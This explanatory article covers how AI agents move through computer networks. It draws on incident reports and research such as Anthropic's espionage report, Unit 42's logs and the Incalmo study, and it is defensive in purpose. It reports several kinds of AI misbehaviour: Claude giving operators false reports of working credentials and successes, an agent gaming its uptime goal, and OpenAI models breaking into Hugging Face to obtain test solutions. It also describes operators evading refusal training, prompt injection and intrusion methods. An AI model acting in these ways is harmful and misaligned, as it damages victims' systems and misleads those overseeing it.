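# AI agents in computer networks: how they move between machines, how fast, and what limits them

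## How networks are broken into, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. With the right tools, an agent can map a computer network, collect passwords and keys, and move from one system to the next with little human direction. Intruders have used agents this way since at least 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known early case, in which a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used the company's model, Claude, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded with a handful.

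Most of what an agent does inside a network follows steps that human intruders worked out long ago. These steps are easier to understand when first explained without AI.

### One intrusion, step by step

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts intruders' methods into 14 groups by purpose. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a short definition of each group. Most of the groups appear in the following story about Tarnside Freight, an invented haulage company with 300 staff, an ordinary office network and a booking system on rented cloud servers.

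A caller who claims to be from the IT help desk talks an accounts clerk into approving a sign-in. The intruder now has a foothold, the first machine or account in the network under their control. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual review by Google's incident response firm Mandiant, attributes 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 to phone calls like this one (voice phishing) and 6% to phishing by email. Exploits, which are attacks on software flaws, were the most common way in, at 32%.

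The clerk's account can do very little, so the intruder tries to find out which shared folders it can open, which servers respond, and who the administrators are. CISA calls this stage discovery, and intruders often do it with tools that come with the operating system.

A script that a developer left on a shared drive two years ago contains a working password for the booking server. A credential is anything that proves the right to act on a system, such as this password or a key, token or certificate. The intruder uses the password to sign in to the booking server. This is lateral movement, which means passing from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation. The time between gaining the foothold and making this move is the breakout time. The new account also has administrator rights, which the clerk never had. Gaining those rights is called privilege escalation.

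The intruder then maps the network again from a better position, finds another credential and moves again, so the stages tend to form a loop.

A single password change at Tarnside could still lock the intruder out, so the intruder adds an account named to look like a backup service. This is persistence, the ability to keep or regain access after restarts, password changes and clean-up. The intruder sends orders to the server and receives results from it through a channel that resembles normal web traffic, which is called command and control. Finally, the intruder compresses the customer database and sends it out in small pieces, which is called exfiltration.

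In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and spies for a median of 122. Kutscher also describes malware that stayed on routers and similar devices for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so if an intrusion lasts longer than that, the record of how the intruder got in may be gone by the time they start looking.

Real intrusions are messier than Tarnside's. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the cryptocurrency exchange's incident report on a theft in October 2026. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the intruders had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom. In September they put a second engineer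 through several rounds of interviews for a job at a fake company, ending with a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers. Five wallets lost 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes.

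### Why credentials and APIs matter as much as machines

The laptops in the Binance case were valuable for what they could sign in to, as is now usual. Companies run much of their computing on rented servers and online services, which they manage through APIs, interfaces that let one program give instructions to another, usually over a network. Companies start servers, copy databases and add users by sending requests to an API. The software that receives a request checks whether it carries a valid credential with the right permissions, but cannot check who is really sending it.

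That credential is often a token, a string of characters that a service issues after a successful login. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for a common type called the bearer token, states that anyone who has one can use it. An intruder who copies a powerful token from a Tarnside developer can create servers or read the booking database without breaking anything, because every system involved is working as designed.

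*What Is the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by the security vendor Trellix, describes an example attack. The intruder tricks someone into giving up a cloud login, changes the account's permissions, creates a new virtual machine outside the firewall rules, steals an access token for a database, uses it to read the database, and copies the contents to their own cloud account. After the initial trick, most of the steps are requests that a legitimate administrator might also make. MITRE's catalogue now covers identity providers (the services that handle logins), online software and cloud infrastructure, as well as Windows, macOS and Linux machines.

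Mandiant's data suggest the same. Exploits began 32% of all the 2025 intrusions it investigated. SecurityWeek reports that they began only 6% of those in cloud systems, where the most common starting points were voice phishing (23%), compromise of an outside supplier (17%) and stolen credentials (16%). According to Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, identity weaknesses played a "material role" in almost 90% of investigations. That phrase can be interpreted broadly, and the company sells security products, so the exact figure deserves less weight than Mandiant's breakdown.

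Intruders can also use stolen tokens to move from one company's systems into another's. Kutscher describes attackers who broke into suppliers of online software, stole keys and tokens, and used them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers. A customer can be broken into this way even if it has patched every machine it owns.

### What an AI agent is

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text. The agent acts only through its scaffold, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its notes and starts further agents. A tool call is a structured request from the model for software to do something, such as run a program or query a service.

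Suppose Tarnside deploys an agent to answer customers who ask about late deliveries. When a customer writes in, the model reads the message and produces a tool call that names the order database and an order number. The scaffold runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model may then make another tool call to get the driver's location, or write a reply, which the scaffold sends. A chatbot would only have given advice on how to look up an order.

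Official definitions are similar. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, also lists external data, memory and planning as parts of an agent. It adds that some agents can start sub-agents to do parts of a job.

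An agent's access initially depends on its scaffold. A model needs tools even to open a file, and with an administrator's token it can delete a database. An agent may also find a stray password or a software flaw that extends its access. According to Anthropic, the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign built their scaffold mostly from existing parts. They connected standard open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. Their own software tracked progress and split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually.

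### Worms, people and agents

Programs were attacking networks on their own long before language models existed. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, following a procedure its author fixed in advance. It finds a machine with a certain flaw, uses the flaw to copy itself there, and repeats. It needs no human instructions as it spreads, and the fastest worms spread before people could respond. But a worm built for one flaw can't break into Tarnside's servers if they lack that flaw. It also can't use the password in the old script unless its author foresaw a script like that one.

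More sophisticated automation had a similar weakness. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs competed to find, exploit and repair software flaws with no human help. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that the programs performed well in the contest. Their methods did not generalise to real networks, which vary, because the programs handled only preset file formats and classes of flaw.

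A human attacker adapts easily to what they find. They can open a script, recognise a password in it, and work out which server it probably belongs to. If the first guess fails, they read the error message and try something else. But they are slow, because they read one file at a time and have to stop to sleep.

An agent can do much of that reading and guessing, with less waiting between steps. Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion in which the attacker left the tactical work to agents that monitored, evaluated, acted and re-planned in real time. The methods were not especially new. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) compares the time in its title with Palo Alto Networks' estimate that people would need about two weeks for the same work. That estimate is a judgement, since nobody ran the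 same intrusion by hand.

In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, getting in and exploring the services inside, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and human review took five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work overall. The human share is a rough figure because the company can see only what passes through Claude.

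Unlike worms, agents can also mislead their operators with false reports. Claude told its operators that it had obtained credentials which turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. A worm moves on when it reaches a machine it can't infect. An agent's false report can waste its operators' time, and the operators in this campaign had to check what Claude gave them.

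The three types overlap in practice. People at keyboards use scripts, and Kutscher mentions malware that queries a language model while it runs, to avoid detection. Not every recent break-in involves an agent. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. Mandiant's assessment covers 2025, and the Unit 42 report came out in September 2026, so the assessment doesn't show how common break-ins involving agents have become since.

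### Whose agent it is

An agent that moves through a network may belong to an intruder or to an organisation that deployed it for legitimate work. This difference determines who can restrain the agent.

In the espionage campaign, the agent belonged to the attackers, so the victims had no control over its tools, its instructions or the machine it ran on. A victim cannot put someone else's agent in a sandbox, a standard precaution that limits which files, machines and networks the code inside it can reach. It can restrict its own systems. Tarnside, for example, could take the password out of the script, limit what the clerk's account can open, and watch for unusual sign-ins. The company that serves the model can also ban the attackers' accounts, as Anthropic did when it identified them over ten days of investigation. Nobody can cut off access this way if the attackers run a downloadable model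 on their own hardware.

An outsider can also hijack the organisation's own agent. Tarnside's delivery agent reads emails from strangers, and one of those emails might contain text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The agent then does what the outsider wants, using Tarnside's credentials. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates it with a procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, while the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

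Binance's AI tool roughly fits this category, although the intruders used it along with an employee's computer that they already controlled. So does QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that, according to Kutscher, checked infected machines for AI tools already installed and used them to search for configuration files. In these cases the owner has far more control than the victim of an attacker's agent, because the owner chose the tool and can limit its permissions before anything goes wrong. The general rule, called least privilege, is that each person, program or agent should have only the permissions its task needs.

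An agent can also exceed its task with no outsider involved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. In a far more serious case, OpenAI (2026) reported that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's solutions. Screening the agent's input for hostile instructions does not prevent this kind of failure, because the instructions are genuine. Tight permissions can still help, as can limits on egress, the traffic that leaves the agent's environment.

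NIST makes similar distinctions. It treats attacks on agents separately from harm done by uncompromised models, and it excludes the use of agents for cyberattacks from its request.

The category an agent falls into can depend on who is classifying it, though. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from end to end. The company did not yet know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later. Its own agent had exceeded its task, and OpenAI could have confined it more tightly beforehand. Hugging Face faced what looked like an attacker's agent and could restrict only its own servers and credentials.

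## How an agent turns a goal into a chain of tool calls

An attacker's agent and Tarnside's delivery agent run the same loop, sometimes for hundreds of turns. According to *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), this became possible from 2020 onward, when models gained the ability to learn a task from a few examples, look things up and use tools.

### One turn of the loop

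Suppose the intruder at Tarnside Freight gives an agent the accounts clerk's login and tells it to find the customer database. The model first reads this goal, some standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a short description. It then writes a plan to see what the account can open, look for credentials and try them. The plan is only more text, and the model can depart from it.

The model then writes a tool call to list the files on the shared drive. The scaffold runs the call and adds the raw output, perhaps 4,000 file names, to the text the model reads next. Many scaffolds cut off long output, so the model never receives the rest.

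The model then interprets the output, which a worm can't do. It picks out one file name that looks like a developer's old script and requests the file's contents. It finds a password in the script and guesses from a comment that the password belongs to the booking server. It records this in its notes as a possible password, not yet tested, and tests it with the next tool call. If the server refuses the password, the model processes the refusal like any other output and tries something else.

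The model can choose a pointless action, request a sensible one in the wrong form, or misread the result. Mistakes in the agent's notes do the most lasting damage, because later steps build on them. If the agent omits the words "not yet tested" from its note about a password, it may spend an hour planning around a password that never worked, and then wrongly tell its operator that it controls the booking server.

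The loop also lets outsiders hijack an agent, because the model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's email in the same text and may treat either as an order. Xu and colleagues call this instruction boundary collapse. They add that when an agent has a long memory and takes many steps, a small compromise can make the whole run fail.

An organisation's own agent can cause a security problem without any outsider being involved. If Tarnside's agent finds the old script while trying to fix a fault, it can read the same password that the intruder's agent found. What it does next depends on which action the model selects and on what the scaffold and the booking server allow.

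### A recorded session

Logs of a real attacker's agent rarely become public, but Unit 42 obtained some because the agent made a mistake. Its operator, a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai, sent it orders through Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the operator's home folder, which exposed the operator's tools, keys, target lists and session logs.

The operator used cheap tools. The scaffold, Hermes Agent, is open-source, and the model came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. The operator used DeepSeek's online service rather than a downloaded copy, so the company could in principle have cut off the account.

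In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code, searched an index of internet-connected machines, and found 84 that ran Langflow. A scan flagged one as vulnerable, but the attack depended on settings that this machine didn't have. The model wrote: "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0." The agent then gave up on Langflow and looked for a more common product.

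The agent compared how widely people used ten families of software and checked which recent attack code was popular on the code-sharing site GitHub. It chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, with about 647,000 installations visible worldwide and 25,209 in China. Part of its reasoning was weak, because it took the attack code's 258 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, as a sign that attackers were already using the code widely.

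The agent sampled about 100 addresses from the Chinese installations and probed around 40. Three ran versions old enough to be vulnerable. One of these had the kind of web form the attack needed, but all its forms required a login. The agent reread the attack code, determined that it only worked on forms open to anyone, and scanned more than 50 other targets for one. It found none, and the log ends there.

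The agent seems to have handled these setbacks alone, since the initial task was the only human instruction that Unit 42 recovered from this session. It didn't break into anything. Working by hand, the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted a different product. "Overall, they weren't very successful," Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew. The site's article, *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, gives three confirmed successes among more than 460 targets but doesn't mention that all three came from the manual work.

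Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin because it could have broken into targets with weaker settings, but the agent checked dozens of machines without finding one. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of manual target analysis in a few minutes. This seems generous, since the operator's manual campaigns used ordinary scanning scripts for similar work. However, the agent did abandon Langflow and choose n8n, which a script could not have done.

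### What the scaffold stores

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window serves as the model's short-term memory, and its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long intrusion can produce far more output than fits in the window.

Accumulated output can cause problems well before it fills the model's context window. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) examined a run in which an agent issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of text, though its model, Claude Sonnet 4, could accept 200,000. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think that clutter like this probably makes models lose track of their overall plan. A detail found on one machine may matter only many steps later, on another machine, after pages of irrelevant output.

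In the simplest remedy, the scaffold has a model summarise the older text, then discards the original. This saves space, but the summary may leave out a detail needed later, such as a password. A safer method is to write notes to files that the model can open again. In the espionage campaign of 2025, according to Anthropic, Claude kept structured text files of the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected and how far each attack had got. The operators could stop and resume days later without reconstructing anything, and could hand an attack over to someone else.

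Incalmo, the system that Singer and colleagues built, keeps a database instead. After each action, ordinary software records any new machines, services and flaws, and the model queries the database when it needs information. The model therefore doesn't have to remember what is on every server. In many trials, however, it stopped after taking one valuable file or machine, without making a query that would have shown further routes.

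### Delegation and the Model Context Protocol

A lead agent can also keep its context short by giving work to sub-agents. It makes a tool call that starts a sub-agent with an instruction, such as "find out which of these 20 servers accept this password". The sub-agent begins with an almost empty context, runs its own loop, and may read 100,000 tokens of output before it sends back a paragraph. Several sub-agents can work at once.

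The lead agent then relies on that paragraph. If a sub-agent wrongly reports that a password works, the lead agent has no raw output that would reveal the error, unless the scaffold requires evidence.

All these agents need tools. Developers used to write a separate connection for each tool, such as a calendar, a database or a web browser, and often had to rewrite it for a different model. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for these connections.

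With MCP, a small program called a server sits in front of each tool. When the scaffold connects, the server sends a list of the tool's functions, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. The scaffold passes this list to the model. When the model requests a function, the scaffold forwards the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. Tarnside could connect its order database this way once and later change the model without rewriting the connection.

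An attacker can put the same kind of server in front of a network scanner. A model can then start the scanner, read its results and pass them to the next tool, though the scanner itself gains no new abilities. Permissions separately determine who may use a given server.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002. A human operator entered a target into the group's framework, which divided the attack into tasks such as scanning, testing credentials and extracting data. Sub-agents running in Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs, carried out the tasks. MCP servers gave them a web browser, code analysis tools and remote control of machines set up for security testing. Another server confirmed that an attack had worked by listening for signals sent back by the target.

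Claude worked on several targets at once, with a separate context for each. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, several per second. This is one of Anthropic's main reasons for believing that no person was typing the instructions.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to be employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attacks into small tasks.

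In one of the successful break-ins, Claude mapped the internal network across several address ranges and identified its databases and other valuable systems. During the campaign, it also extracted credentials from configuration files and worked out which services each one gave access to.

Humans chose the targets and decided when to go from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave an example in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Claude would list everything it had found on a target, and a person had to review the list before the next stage started.

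Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work is hard to interpret because the company has described that work in different ways. Its report applies the estimate to "tactical work" and puts the humans' share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", judging by the speed, number and pattern of requests. In testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, applied it to tasks. A share of tasks can differ a lot from a share of effort. If Claude runs nine scans and a person then decides which system to attack, Claude has done 90% of the tasks, but perhaps not 90% of the important work.

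Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Neither figure appears to include the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the system.

The humans stayed involved partly because Claude invented results. It reported credentials that didn't work and sometimes said it had succeeded when it had failed, Graham testified, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Their approval points let humans make the risky decisions and also kept false results from one phase from being used as the starting point for the next.

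### What outsiders doubted

Anthropic published its account on 13 November 2025, and security researchers soon objected that they couldn't check it. A report on an intrusion normally lists indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which other organisations can search for in their own logs. Anthropic listed none, and The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that it didn't name any of the hacking tools either. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

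Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with, and had chosen not to release them publicly. This helps those organisations, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account. MITRE ATT&CK now has an entry that matches the campaign to about two dozen known techniques, but its details come from Anthropic's report, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

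Critics also questioned how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had actually accelerated, how often humans had stepped in, or how reliable the output was. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was if most of the attacks failed, and whether a more traditional campaign would have broken into more organisations. Nobody can answer that from the published facts, because there is no comparable campaign without AI. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that other users found evasive and unreliable.

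Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Even if he was right about the motive, the intrusions could still have happened as described. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model when they could run their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Anthropic attributes the intrusions to Chinese state hackers because of the network they used to hide their access, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays.

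The general claim that agents can do most of the hands-on work in an intrusion has since become more plausible. Unit 42 also investigated the 2026 breach that took under ten hours, which was separate from the Hermes Agent campaign, and found that the attacker had left the tactical work to agents. The specific figures for GTG-1002 still come only from Anthropic.

### A model that plans while other software acts

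Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. They used 40 simulated office networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The networks contained publicly known software flaws and common mistakes such as unprotected passwords. A system succeeded on a network if it reached at least one important machine or file in any of five attempts, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

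Earlier systems had the model write its own low-level commands. The best of them on these tests still did badly, even though its prompt was written with an expert from a leading AI company. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, and it got 6 to 41% of the relevant tasks wrong. One failed step could block later ones, since an agent that doesn't get into the first server never finds out what that server connects to.

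Incalmo gives the model five high-level actions: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and send data out. The model combines them in short programs, for example to scan every network it has found. Ordinary software, with no language model inside, then carries out each action. To move to a server, this software looks up the server's known flaws, finds a matching attack in a library and runs it. It also keeps a steady connection to every machine already taken, whereas the earlier agents often relied on repeating the original attack.

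| Who carries out the steps | Model that plans | Networks where it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in the best earlier system | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Incalmo's ordinary software | Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Incalmo's ordinary software | Ten models, tested separately | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Incalmo without the five high-level actions | Ten models, tested separately | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo with a language model for every action | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

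Without the high-level actions, the models failed on every network, even though they could still query the database and choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions, similar to the ones that Incalmo's software combines. Removing their access to the database and to a service that suggests routes did less harm, and the models succeeded on one to five fewer of the ten networks.

Singer and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mattered more than model size. Their results fit that conclusion, but they also supplied the library of attacks and built the networks, so the software already contained much of the skill. The 37 successes show how well a model can plan when reliable tools carry out its decisions. An attack counted as a success if it obtained one important file, and Incalmo obtained everything of value on only 9 of the 40 networks.

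One network was modeled on the 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. The real attackers entered two public web servers through a flaw disclosed two months earlier. On one of the servers they found plain-text passwords, which they used to get into database servers and copy data from 48 databases.

In the replica, Claude Sonnet 4 first had Incalmo scan the public servers and break into one of them, but this did not get it any further. It then broke into the other, searched it and found passwords, which it used to take over the database servers. It copied the data out through a web server. Incalmo copied the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes. (In another passage, Singer and colleagues say the replica has 25 databases.) Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model, also copied all the data when it used Incalmo. When Sonnet 4 had to write its own commands, it got only one file.

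On the three networks where Incalmo failed, continuing the attack required scanning again from inside. The models didn't seem to allow for a network looking different from another position, which a human intruder takes for granted. No one was defending any of the networks, and Incalmo used only publicly known flaws.

The models in these tests are now several generations old, and newer ones succeed more often in controlled tests. Models also do more of the work themselves in real attacks. Claude wrote some of its own attack code in the 2025 espionage campaign, and in several intrusions from 2026, criminals gave a model a general aim and left it to write and run whatever scripts it needed. The models in the Incalmo tests were worst at writing and running their own scripts.

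### How attackers' scaffolds have developed since

Those intrusions appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical, so they show what some attackers have managed to do but can't be used to estimate how often attackers succeed.

One group, GTG-10007, used much the same architecture as GTG-1002. A lead agent divided the work among many sub-agents running in parallel. Saved files carried target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions from one session to the next. Anthropic believes the operators live in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations, took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and got into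 a retailer's live systems.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, left the scripting to the model. An operator might give the model a stolen credential and ask for whatever data the credential could reach. The model then studied the systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and repeated this until it finished. Anthropic writes that operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. Such operators would struggle to notice when the model made something up.

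Some attackers have built checks into the scaffold for this reason. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, ran agents whose findings had to pass a second test for working access before they were added to the results. GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist who worked alone, used sub-agents to vet findings from different AI models. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. That is a much better result than the Hermes Agent campaign's, but Anthropic picked the case because it was notable, and the activist also had a previously unknown way into websites.

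Another group, GTG-20006, used the loop to keep its malware hidden. Anthropic links the group to Russian intelligence gathering. Its agents watched for signs that security products had detected its programs, then changed and rebuilt each detected program until the product no longer caught it. Detection results are convenient feedback for an agent because they are quick and hard to misread.

The framework that Klein described in 2025 as the hardest part to build is now partly available for download. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same scaffolding. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that how attackers organise their AI now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. A downloaded scaffold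 is not enough by itself, since the Zhuhai operator also had a ready-made one and the agent still failed to get into any system.

In most of the 2026 cases, people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. Anthropic says humans directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it describes.

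## How agents get from one machine or account to the next

How far an agent gets from its foothold depends partly on the agent and partly on which of the victim's systems give access to which others. Security engineers often draw these connections as a graph, in which each point, or node, is a machine, an account or a service. An arrow runs from node A to node B when something found on A, such as a password in a file or a permission that an account already has, lets its holder act on B.

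The idea is much older than AI agents. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) described "identity snowball attacks", in which an intruder takes over one computer, uses the accounts of the people logged in to it to get into other computers, and repeats the process there. In *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, a 2015 Microsoft essay, John Lambert wrote that defenders list what they own, while intruders follow the connections. He later described any infrastructure as a graph of credentials, dependencies and entitlements (the permissions that accounts hold).

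### The reachable set

The reachable set is all the machines and accounts an intruder can get to from a given foothold, using what can be found on the way. Anyone who has the whole graph can work it out by starting with the foothold, adding every node that an arrow from the set points to, and repeating until a round adds nothing new.

A simplified model of Tarnside Freight's network has ten nodes, including a code repository, a build system and a secrets manager. The code repository stores the company's source code and the history of changes to it. The build system takes new code from the repository, tests it and installs it, usually automatically. The secrets manager is a protected store of passwords and keys. Programs request them when needed, so developers don't have to write them into the code.

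| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's account | Shared drive | The clerk has permission to open it |
| Shared drive | Booking server | An old script contains the password |
| Booking server | Customer database | The server stores the database login |
| Delivery agent | Customer database | The agent looks up orders there |
| Code repository | Build system | The build system runs the code it finds in the repository |
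| Build system | Secrets manager | The build system fetches keys to install new software |
| Secrets manager | Cloud administrator account | The secrets manager holds the account's key |
| Secrets manager | Payroll system | The secrets manager holds the payroll password |
| Cloud administrator account | Booking server | The administrator controls all rented servers |
| Cloud administrator account | Delivery agent | The agent runs on a rented server |

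An intruder who starts with the clerk's account reaches the shared drive in the first round, the booking server in the second and the customer database in the third. The fourth round adds nothing, so the reachable set has four nodes, including the clerk's account. Tarnside's IT manager could reasonably think of the other six nodes as separate from the office systems. Arrows lead from those six to the booking server, but none lead from it back to them.

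Now suppose a developer wants the booking server to download its own updates, and stores a token for the code repository on it. The server only needs to read the code, but the developer also gives the token permission to change it, to save trouble later. This adds an arrow from the booking server to the repository. The third round now adds the repository as well as the customer database. The fourth adds the build system, the fifth the secrets manager, the sixth the cloud administrator account and payroll, and the seventh the delivery agent. The token has increased the reachable set from four nodes to all ten, and removing one arrow can shrink it just as much.

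A read-only token would have been less dangerous. It would have exposed the code and any passwords in it, but an intruder couldn't have used it to change what the build system runs. A more careful graph would therefore have separate nodes for reading the repository and for changing it.

SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) repeats security researcher Elad Shamir's rule that anything a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. Tarnside's arrangement breaks this rule. Payroll depends on the secrets manager, which depends on the build system, which depends on the repository, which now depends on the booking server. The booking server's password is in a script that the clerk can open. Payroll is therefore no safer than the clerk's account, even if the payroll software has no flaws.

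The arrows are the same whoever controls the agent, but the starting node differs. An attacker's own agent starts wherever the attacker got in. An outsider who hijacks the delivery agent starts with that agent's permissions and can reach only the agent and the customer database. If Tarnside also used a software-writing agent that could change the repository, an outsider who hijacked it could reach eight of the ten nodes. The agent could reach the same eight if it exceeded its task with no outsider involved. Tarnside can work out which nodes each agent could reach before it deploys either one.

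In practice, arrows often have conditions. *URSID* (2023) formally models each node as a machine paired with an account on it, and an arrow may require the intruder to have already obtained a secret. The intruder can hold many of these positions at once, and so can follow an arrow that requires things from two places. If Tarnside's payroll system accepted logins only from the office network, an intruder would need both the password from the secrets manager and control of an office computer.

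Intruders keep their earlier access as they gain more, so as long as nobody revokes any of it, the order in which they explore doesn't change which machines and accounts they can eventually reach. A poor order takes longer, which gives defenders more time to respond.

### Why agents suit this search

Tarnside's reachable set was easy to calculate because the table already listed the arrows. An intruder starts with one node and has to discover the rest. Ordinary software can find some of them. For example, BloodHound, a SpecterOps tool that both defenders and intruders use, graphs a company's accounts and permissions. But if a two-year-old script contains the password for the booking server, the company's official list of permissions won't show that, and someone has to read the script to find it.

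Language models can quickly read code, configuration files and logs, and combine clues from all three. For example, a model might find an unlabeled key in a settings file, the name of the service that uses it in a code comment, and that service's address in a log.

An agent that has read the file where it found a credential can better judge which service to try it on. Suppose an intruder has found 40 credentials and 200 services that accept logins, which makes 8,000 combinations. A script can try them all, but many services lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and thousands of refused logins are easy to notice. The agent can start with the most likely service for each credential.

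The agent also needs to record what each credential opens, because a password it found in the first hour may work on a service it finds in the fifth. In the intrusion Unit 42 investigated, which lasted under ten hours, one agent's job was to sort tokens, source code and settings and work out which system each one unlocked. Several others tested access to cloud accounts, login services, build systems and online software in parallel. These details come from a diagram in Unit 42's report, which *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes in German.

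Lateral movement is still difficult for agents. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tested language-model agents on it in a controlled Windows network because its steps depend on one another. An agent has to explore, get access, obtain credentials, gain privileges and check that each step worked. *Autonomous Adversary* warns that agents may explore too little, misuse their tools, invent results or focus on the wrong thing. Too little exploration can be especially damaging, because an agent that never opens the old script at Tarnside won't find the booking server's password or anything beyond it. The reachable set is therefore the most an agent could get, and a real agent may get much less, as Incalmo did on most of its 40 test networks.

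### Remote logins and API requests

The older way to move is by remote login. The intruder uses a password or key to open a session on another machine and runs programs there, as an administrator might. This requires a network connection to the machine, which a firewall may block. The login normally leaves a record, and security software may detect the programs the intruder runs.

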